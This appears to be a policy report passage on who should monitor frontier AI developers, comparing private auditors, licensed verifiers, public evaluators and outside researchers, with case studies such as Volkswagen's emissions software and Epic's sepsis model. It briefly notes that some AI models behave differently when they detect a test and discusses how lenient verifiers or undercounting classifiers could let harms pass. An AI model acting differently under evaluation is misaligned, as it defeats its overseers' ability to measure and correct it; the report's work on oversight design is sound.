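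The auditing proposal has stricter rules on conflicts than the AEF-1 checklist. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. People would have to wait through a cooling-off period before moving from an AI company to auditing it, or in the other direction. An audit firm could sell consulting services to a company it audits only if it kept strict boundaries between the two kinds of work. These rules would have covered the former OpenAI employee in Bak-Coleman's example, but they might not satisfy Bak-Coleman, because Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts.

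A limit on revenue from any one client is harder to apply. Other professions often treat dependence on a client as a threat once that client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An audit firm with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or having audit firms also work for other kinds of client.

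Auditor shopping means approaching several auditors and hiring the one most likely to be lenient. The proposed remedy is a standard contract that gives every auditor the same access, independence and reporting duties. A company then couldn't pick an auditor for agreeing to see less, but it could still pick one known for generous judgements. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want research into ways of paying auditors that don't involve the client, such as fees from insurers or a levy on the industry. They hoped for progress by the end of 2026 but recommended no particular scheme. Their framework implies that one will eventually be needed, because an audit qualifies as AAL-3 only if someone other than the audited company pays for it.

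The full report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could publish a summary, which the auditor would have to certify as fair. The company could also correct factual errors in a draft at set points, with its comments kept on record. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about whatever it was withholding. Financial auditors have a similar rule. This rule would give an evaluator more leverage than most items on a conflict-of-interest form, because withholding information would count against the company.

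Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have relevant experience, but they would also benefit if demand for audits grew. The proposal does, however, include an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials.

### Licensed verification organisations

A voluntary audit does nothing about a developer that declines one. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a market of private regulators supervised by government. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, has promoted a similar design based on independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a critical response to Freedman, sets out how it would work:

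1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, without dictating how to achieve them.
2. It licenses IVOs to check whether developers meet the standards.
3. A developer that opts in must obtain a certificate from a licensed IVO. In return, it gains partial protection from some kinds of legal liability.
4. An IVO that fails to ensure the outcomes can lose its licence.

Freedman argues that this separates two jobs that politicians tend to mix. Elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would find out whether a system stays within that limit, which would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Competition between IVOs should also improve the science, because each would want better ways to measure safety. Leaving the methods to specialists is also practical, because a legislature that wrote particular tests into law would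 struggle to keep up with changes to the systems. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a system that passed last month may behave differently today, so evaluators have to keep testing as developers release updates.

Scholl, a policy analyst, doubts that facts can be insulated in this way, and gives the example of vaccines, which are still politically contested even though they have been proven safe. The main objection, though, is that developers would choose and pay the IVOs, so an IVO that was faster, cheaper and no stricter than the law required would win business. Scholl compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave top ratings to bad packages of loans despite having government recognition. In some markets customers want strict checks, because the buyer of a building doesn't want it to burn down. But some buyers of AI systems might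 find a lenient verifier attractive, since much of the harm could fall on other people.

The threshold example shows how a lenient IVO could win a client without lying. Suppose the government allows a chatbot of that size 500 harmful conversations a month, and the company reports 400. A careful IVO tests the classifier with planted cases, estimates that the true number is about 1,000 and refuses the certificate. A lenient one accepts the company's count and grants the certificate. Both can say they compared the evidence with the government's standard. To prevent this, the government would have to specify the measurement method as well as the limit, which would remove some of the freedom the design is supposed to give.

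Freedman's design addresses this by putting an IVO's licence at risk. How well that deters leniency depends on how soon a bad certificate would come to light. Suppose leniency brings an IVO an extra $2 million in profit a year, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million. Strictness is more profitable only if leniency raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by more than 10 percentage points. If a lax certificate would lead to a disaster once in a hundred years, the IVO's expected loss is $200,000 a year, a tenth of the gain. Scholl makes the same point about the rating agencies, whose penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival. For frequent harms, such as the bad conversations above, the threat of losing the licence could be a much better deterrent.

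The two designs also differ in how a verifier can penalize a developer that falls short. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier could impose a meaningful penalty and keep the client. According to Scholl, Fathom's version has no such intermediate penalty, so an IVO can punish a developer only by giving up the fees that developer pays.

Randomly assigning IVOs to developers would end the shopping. Scholl objects that it would also end the competition meant to drive innovation. That seems too pessimistic, because a government could let IVOs compete for assignments without letting developers choose among them. It could recheck a sample of certificates and give more work to the IVOs whose results held up. Rechecking would also expose leniency sooner. If the government rechecked one of a lenient IVO's certificates each year and had a 50% chance of exposing the problem, the expected loss in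 the example would rise from $200,000 to $10 million.

The quality of certificates matters more if they give developers liability protection. Brundage and colleagues think the case for protection is strongest where users deliberately misuse a system in ways that even best practice couldn't plausibly have prevented. They warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Liability protection could also keep information from the public. Victims who sue can obtain a company's internal records through the courts, but not if a certificate blocks the case at the start.

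So a licensing scheme would need officials who can recheck a certificate and judge whether an IVO's methods are good enough for a licence. Those officials would need access to the developer's systems and the skill to test them, and governments' shortage of that skill was one reason for turning to private evaluators.

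## The case for monitors chosen, paid or employed by a public body

If a government has to hire experts to supervise private verifiers anyway, it could also choose the monitor instead of leaving that to the company, or do the monitoring itself, as supporters of public monitoring want. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent, and that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff of California argued in October that voluntary restraint is hard to sustain because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its rivals, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

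There are three main ways to act on this view. A public body can assign private auditors to companies and supervise them. A levy or shared fund can pay the auditors, so that no company pays its own auditor. Or officials can do the measuring themselves.

### An audit oversight board

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the most detailed case for supervised private auditors. It compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and concludes that if a company picks and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may be no different from a self-audit.

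Their examples include an audit commissioned by HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. The audit covered the documents for one of the company's assessments but did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor turned out to have earned large consulting fees from it. The AI board would set the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who broke the rules. It could also make auditors rotate between companies and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

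The power to set the scope of audits matters most for monitoring. In the threshold example, the board could tell every auditor to ask for the stored scores and a list of changes to the classifier. A company could then not get a clean report by finding an auditor who would accept the monthly totals alone.

Under a copy of the PCAOB, however, companies would still choose their auditors. American companies choose and pay their financial auditors, and the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work. Raji and colleagues therefore go further than the PCAOB model and favour having a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. The evidence they cite includes a randomised trial with pollution auditors.

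Auditors also need to know where to look. Raji and colleagues suggest a national incident reporting system, through which anyone could complain about an AI system. Regulators would look for systems that drew repeated complaints and offer outside auditors contracts or bounties to inspect them. The US Food and Drug Administration already uses reports of side effects this way. One study found that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But some groups complain less than others. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets, so regulators would have to adjust for who complains and seek out people who don't. A rejected job applicant can't complain about a ranking program without knowing that the employer used one, so Raji and colleagues also want companies to disclose where they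 use such systems.

They consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Every audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information, so they reject trade secrecy as an excuse for denying access. The board could vet auditors and limit each one's access to what the audit requires. Companies wouldn't always have to hand over their models. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests facial recognition systems through an interface that protects the models.

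Every audit report would go into a registry, with summaries available to the public or to vetted applicants. A company could no longer use a confidentiality agreement to hide a bad report. Raji and colleagues accept some secrecy as an incentive to fix problems. The PCAOB, for instance, doesn't publish certain defects in an audit firm's work if the firm corrects them within 12 months. A year would be a long time to leave users of a deployed chatbot uninformed.

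### A shared fund to pay assessors

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, concentrate on the money. Their AI Assessment Fund would work as follows:

1. Leading AI companies contribute in proportion to their investment in general-purpose AI. At the suggested rate of 0.05% of capital spending, a company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, and philanthropists could add to it.
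2. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with input from industry and civil society.
3. The fund decides who qualifies as an assessor, based on things like security practices and experience of attacking AI systems to find their flaws. It also keeps a list of approved methods, which can change with the technology.
4. The fund selects and pays the assessors.
5. Assessors get enough access to do the work, for example in a secure environment that protects the model.
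6. After a set period, an assessor has to stop working with the same company.
7. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

The contributions look sufficient. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of their two most thorough levels of audit at several million dollars a year, and even the smallest contribution in this range would cover that.

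The plan is weaker on enforcement. A company could stop contributing or refuse access, and a nonprofit funded by the industry would struggle to punish it. If five companies contributed equally and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. The assessors would also depend on the industry as a whole, which could use its influence over the eligibility rules to exclude the strictest assessors. Parliament or Congress could address both problems by making the contribution a compulsory levy and having a public body appoint the fund's managers.

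### Measurement by officials

The third approach is for governments to build their own tools for measuring AI. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that AI keeps surprising governments because they lack timely information about it. Officials measure inflation and traffic continuously, but they tend to learn about AI by convening experts when the need arises, which is slow. Whittlestone and Clark expect that if governments don't measure AI, companies will fund measurement that suits their commercial interests. Clark later worked with Hadfield to propose the market of private regulators.

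They want governments to do much of the work in-house. Officials who learn to measure AI can advise other departments and use their tools to study new questions, and the government depends less on contractors. Universities and firms could still do some of the work, as long as the government set the objectives and kept the main datasets and search tools. Like Fathom, they want the testing to be continuous.

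Advocates of public monitors take NIST's work on facial recognition as their model. In 2019 NIST published tests of more than a hundred systems and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But Raji and colleagues point out that NIST had tested such systems for years without checking for those differences. It began checking only after Gender Shades, a 2018 study by outside researchers, had found them in commercial products. Gender Shades built on a NIST dataset and method, so NIST deserves some credit for that study. Still, official tests can miss a serious problem for years if nobody in the agency thinks to look for it.

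Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would also give governments no more access than an ordinary customer when they test commercially available systems. Officials could send a chatbot 100 dangerous requests and count how many it answered, but they couldn't see how many real users made such requests or whether the company's classifier flagged them. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested tracking concrete cases of harm nationally, but officials would need the company's logs to track harms that victims don't report.

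Government institutes now get more access than that, by agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements, and in late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release. Their staff don't depend on the companies for pay, but the institutes, much like METR, depend on them for access, which the companies can withdraw because it is voluntary.

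A law could make access compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. The paper also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors.

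### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records, and became law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms:

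- **Selection.** The developer chooses the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- **Pay.** The developer pays, but may not make the fee depend on the findings.
- **Access.** The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
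- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow.

The state requires the audit but lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that supporters of public monitoring object to. The audit provisions also don't require rotation or a cooling-off period. An auditor's staff could be discussing jobs with the developer, as in the METR case, as long as the report disclosed the conflict. Officials can demand to see the report, but only with the developer's redactions.

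The audit is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the Act, chiefly to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. That framework concerns catastrophic risks, defined in the Act as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The auditor would usefully examine the developer's procedures for identifying critical safety incidents, but the audit might not cover a chatbot that harmed a thousand people in separate conversations.

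California had not adopted a similar requirement by July 2026. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states ask large developers to describe their use of third-party assessment, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But a developer can describe an assessment that isn't independent or thorough.

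### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the measuring.

| Proposal | Stage | Who measures | Government's power |
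| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; Rep. Lori Trahan outlined a revision in November | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Can suspend development or deployment over an imminent catastrophic risk; sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Announced by Schiff on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Must approve an advanced model before release |
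| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with backers from both parties | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block a release |

FRONTIER is close to the licensing design that Fathom promotes, and Fathom (2026) welcomed it as a competitive market of verifiers. Under the earlier discussion draft, large developers would have hired a licensed auditor every six months and given it full access to their records, staff and systems. The July bill has two tiers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A large developer needs a competent third party to certify that it complies with its chosen framework, while a very large one needs a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are adequate. The higher tier improves on an Illinois audit, because a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. But developers choose their verifiers,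 so they could shop for a lenient one. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model.

MONITOR gives the government more power over releases than FRONTIER does, but it also relies on outside verifiers to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues don't specify who would choose or pay them. If the developer did, officials would decide whether to approve a model based on evidence from a firm the developer had hired.

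SAFE AI comes closest to the principle that those being monitored should neither choose nor pay their monitor. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could see much that a visiting auditor couldn't, and would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. But most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, and Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to publish the evaluators' findings. Like MONITOR, the draft concentrates on testing before deployment.

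The White House is acting faster, but it also leaves the hiring to companies. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Expertise, capture and political pressure

Raji and colleagues criticized company-controlled audits, but like Brundage and colleagues, they doubted governments' expertise and speed, and they thought a fully public inspection system unlikely in the near term. When the FDA assessed medical devices that use AI, for example, it relied largely on the companies' own test results. More recently, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises the same worry about the office that would license verifiers.

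Lack of money need not stop a public body from inspecting frontier developers. The draft behind FRONTIER would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. Split among five developers, that is $20 million each per year, several times what Brundage and colleagues expect a thorough audit to cost. CAISI has other work to do, and AI companies can outbid it for staff, but it would have a manageable number of companies to inspect. Too many businesses build products on those companies' models for public inspectors to cover. For hospitals, banks and employers that use AI, a board that assigns and supervises private auditors is more realistic.

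A public monitor can also grow too close to the industry. Raji and colleagues cite research suggesting that food safety inspectors who often visit the same premises may gain expertise but also become more exposed to social pressure and even bribery. A government evaluator who worked inside an AI company every day would face similar pressure, and might hope for a job there. Rotation would help, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems, and studies of rotating financial auditors found mixed benefits. A cooling-off period before evaluators could join the company would preserve more knowledge, though it might deter some applicants.

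Political pressure is harder to guard against. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An official in that administration who found a serious danger in an American model might hesitate to report it. A government could also use an unfavourable test to punish a company it disliked. Supporters of public monitoring can reply that the monitor need not be part of a government department. Raji and colleagues would allow their board to be a separate public interest institution, and its members could have fixed terms.

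Having more than one public monitor would also help. FRONTIER originally barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas that included third-party audits. Trahan's revision would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state's auditors might then contradict a federal agency that played down a danger.

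### Secrecy in the US testing framework

The current US arrangement shows that a public monitor may tell the public little. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. The order expressly ruled out its use to create a mandatory licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also considers the government's combined actions a de facto licensing regime.

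In November The Information reported that officials would not disclose details of the AI testing scheme ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework"). Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or benefited from political favour. Anthropic's reports on its own incidents give readers more to check.

Officials have reasons to keep test questions secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and questions about biological weapons could be dangerous in themselves. But neither reason justifies withholding the names of the models tested, the length of the tests, the standard applied or the overall result. The FDA reviews confidential applications for medical devices and publishes a summary of each device's safety and effectiveness after its decision. Congress could require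 similar summaries for AI models.

Illinois has taken a small step in this direction. From 2029, officials must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents they have reviewed. But the state's law exempts incident reports, unredacted audits and auditors' working papers from public records requests.

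## The case for outsiders with their own data and legal protection

A public records exemption like the one in Illinois covers only records the state holds. It doesn't stop a journalist from testing a chatbot, or a hospital from comparing an AI system's predictions with what happened to its patients. Some supporters of independent monitoring therefore look to outsiders who gather their own data, including researchers, journalists, customers, users and the people who run public incident databases. No company or agency chooses them or has to approve what they publish. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) argues that conformity assessments check whether a system follows the rules, while researchers and civil society groups look for harm, and that Europe needs both.

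### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known success of this kind began as an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. In 2012 researchers were finding that diesels on European roads emitted high levels of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. According to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, hoped to use diesels sold in the United States to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It gave Carder and Besch's team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure emissions from some of these cars.

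In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. The West Virginia team instead put a portable measuring system in each car and drove it along five routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and steep hills. Two of the cars also went through the official test at a state laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, report these NOx results:

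| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route | Not tested |

The team had ruled out the obvious innocent explanations. The cars' computers showed no faults, and the team had compared the portable system with the laboratory's instruments. The engines were also warm, so emissions should have been lower than after a cold start. But the team couldn't say why the Volkswagens polluted so much on the road, and it warned against generalising from three cars.

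The cause was software that recognised the official speed pattern, kept the emission controls fully on during a test, and cut them back in normal driving. After the team published its results in March 2014, California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For over 18 months, Volkswagen staff blamed innocent technical problems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Meanwhile, they installed an update that made the software better at spotting a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel, and told regulators it would improve emissions.

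Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the outside researchers with raising the alarm. The first notice covered about 482,000 cars, and the total later reached about 590,000, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen's settlement with the EPA required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment.

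A small grant was enough to find the discrepancy, but getting an explanation took regulators with power over car sales. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test. However, a chatbot subscriber sees only their own conversations with it, while anyone who buys a car can measure everything that comes out of its exhaust.

### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital is better placed to evaluate an AI system than a chatbot subscriber is, because it holds both the system's predictions and the records of what happened to the patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model regularly gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

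Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model against their hospital's records in 2021. They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

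At the hospital's threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 6,971 stays, nearly one in five. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it did little to catch what doctors had overlooked.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But a hospital that saw only Epic's information sheet could not have recalculated the result under another definition.

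Some of the model's inputs, such as orders for antibiotics, reflect a doctor's suspicion that the patient already has sepsis. A second study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), therefore tested the model on 77,582 stays at three cut-off points. The AUROC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge and 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, no better than guessing, with only scores from before any sign of treatment, when a warning would have been most useful.

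Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and published evidence that it helped patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, who received either ordinary care or care with a sepsis warning that also went to a pharmacist. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the warnings as Epic's. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours with ordinary care, and patients in the warning group spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial can't separate the model's effect from the pharmacist's, but it shows that a model with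 weak predictions can still be useful in a well-designed workflow.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. This time the outside results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. False alarms remained common, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

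Even with independent data, an evaluation's result depends on its method. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays in a Boston hospital network. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted each stay once, by its highest relevant score. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they counted the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong and colleagues' figures comparable to the 0.62 were higher, at 0.75 to 0.85, perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model.

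A hospital that buys software from Epic is only a second party, yet the Michigan team published results that reflected badly on its supplier. In this case, having the data mattered more than having no commercial tie. But few customers have the data to do the same. An employer that uses a program to rank job applicants, for example, never learns how the ones it rejected would have performed.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

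Outsiders who don't hold the data may have to ask the company for it. Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let a team of academics study how its platforms affected politics. The academics chose the questions and study designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say on the text, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that the company did not pay the academics.

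These are better terms than most AI evaluators get. An outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, also watched the project throughout. In an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner stood by his view that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, and that the academics could not have done them without Meta. But he considered this "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for future collaborations. In a passage quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, he wrote that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

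A dispute over one of the experiments shows what can go wrong. The researchers replaced some users' algorithmic Facebook feeds with chronological ones. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the algorithm, and many readers took this as evidence in the algorithm's favour. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the algorithm around the election, during the experiment, and that the paper didn't report them. The researchers had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithm.

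Suppose, for illustration, that untrustworthy sources supply 10% of the ordinary feed, 6% of the emergency feed and 8% of the time-ordered feed. The time-ordered feed then looks two percentage points worse than the emergency feed but two points better than the ordinary one. Both measurements are accurate, but they support opposite conclusions about how Facebook works in a normal month.

Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study. The company and its research partners also said it had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Slashdot's repost of a news report. The journal *Science* did not issue a correction. If Meta did tell the researchers about the changes, the academics are partly to blame for leaving them out of the paper. Readers still could not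 have learned of the omission by reading the paper.

Permission to study a platform can also end. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* complained in October 2024 that there was no similar partnership for that year's election and that Meta had made its platforms harder to study.

### Data access under Article 40

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to platforms' internal data, so that they don't depend on the companies' permission. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can request this data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The article covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated.

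A researcher applies to a national regulator, not to the company. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show they can protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. The Commission's detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler route to public data.

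Under this system, researchers could ask a platform for a list of the changes it made to its algorithm during an election without relying on its goodwill. They couldn't repeat the Meta experiment, though, because Article 40 gives them access to data but not the power to change what users see.

The larger gap for AI is coverage. Recommendation algorithms on the largest platforms are AI systems, so Article 40 already opens some deployed AI to outside study. But it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service, and it doesn't cover a program that ranks job applicants. Hartmann and colleagues found that the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave researchers and civil society no equivalent right. They wanted one for high-risk systems at least, and wanted access under the Digital Services Act extended to investigative journalists and campaign groups. Article 37 of the Digital Services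 Act separately requires annual audits of the largest platforms, but the platforms hire the auditors.

### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

Anyone can test a public chatbot by using it, but a serious test looks a lot like misuse. A researcher who sends 500 requests for help with a cyberattack, worded to get past the safeguards, will probably trigger the same classifiers as a criminal would. The company may close the account, and its terms of service may give it grounds to sue. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of access and legal threats among the risks to researchers who probe models.

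A safe harbour would protect testers who act in good faith. The company would promise not to sue them, or a law would prevent it from suing. The company would also agree not to suspend their accounts, or to restore them after an appeal. In return, testers would follow rules such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first and leaving other people's data alone. Software security already has legal protections and standard ways to report flaws, but general-purpose AI lacked them as of an October 2024 expert workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that it wasn't even clear whom to notify about a flaw in a model that other companies had built into their products.

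A company could reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Registering testers in advance would help it tell the two apart, but a dishonest company could then treat testers' accounts differently, much as Volkswagen's software changed how its cars ran when it detected an emissions test. A better rule would let testers work unannounced and claim protection afterwards, with records to prove what they did. Someone other than the company should also judge whether they acted in good faith. If the company makes that judgment and can withdraw its promise of protection at any time, testers' independence still depends on its permission.

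### Donated conversations and incident databases

Users can supply evidence that testers can't create. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and some chatbots let users download their history. Users can then give their conversations to researchers. WildChat offered people free access to a chatbot if they agreed to have their conversations collected.

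People who donate their conversations are unlikely to be typical users. A fraudster won't donate, while someone a chatbot has hurt may be especially keen to. If 2,000 users gave 100 conversations each, and 1 in 10,000 was harmful, as in the threshold example, the researchers would have about 20 harmful conversations, but they couldn't tell whether the rate among users in general was higher or lower. Donated conversations are much more useful for learning how a harm develops over weeks of messages, which a tester with a list of questions would struggle to reproduce.

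Public incident databases collect cases from many AI systems. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors link each incident to published reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news stories. Both can show that a type of harm has happened, and a developer or regulator can search them for precedents before approving a new product.

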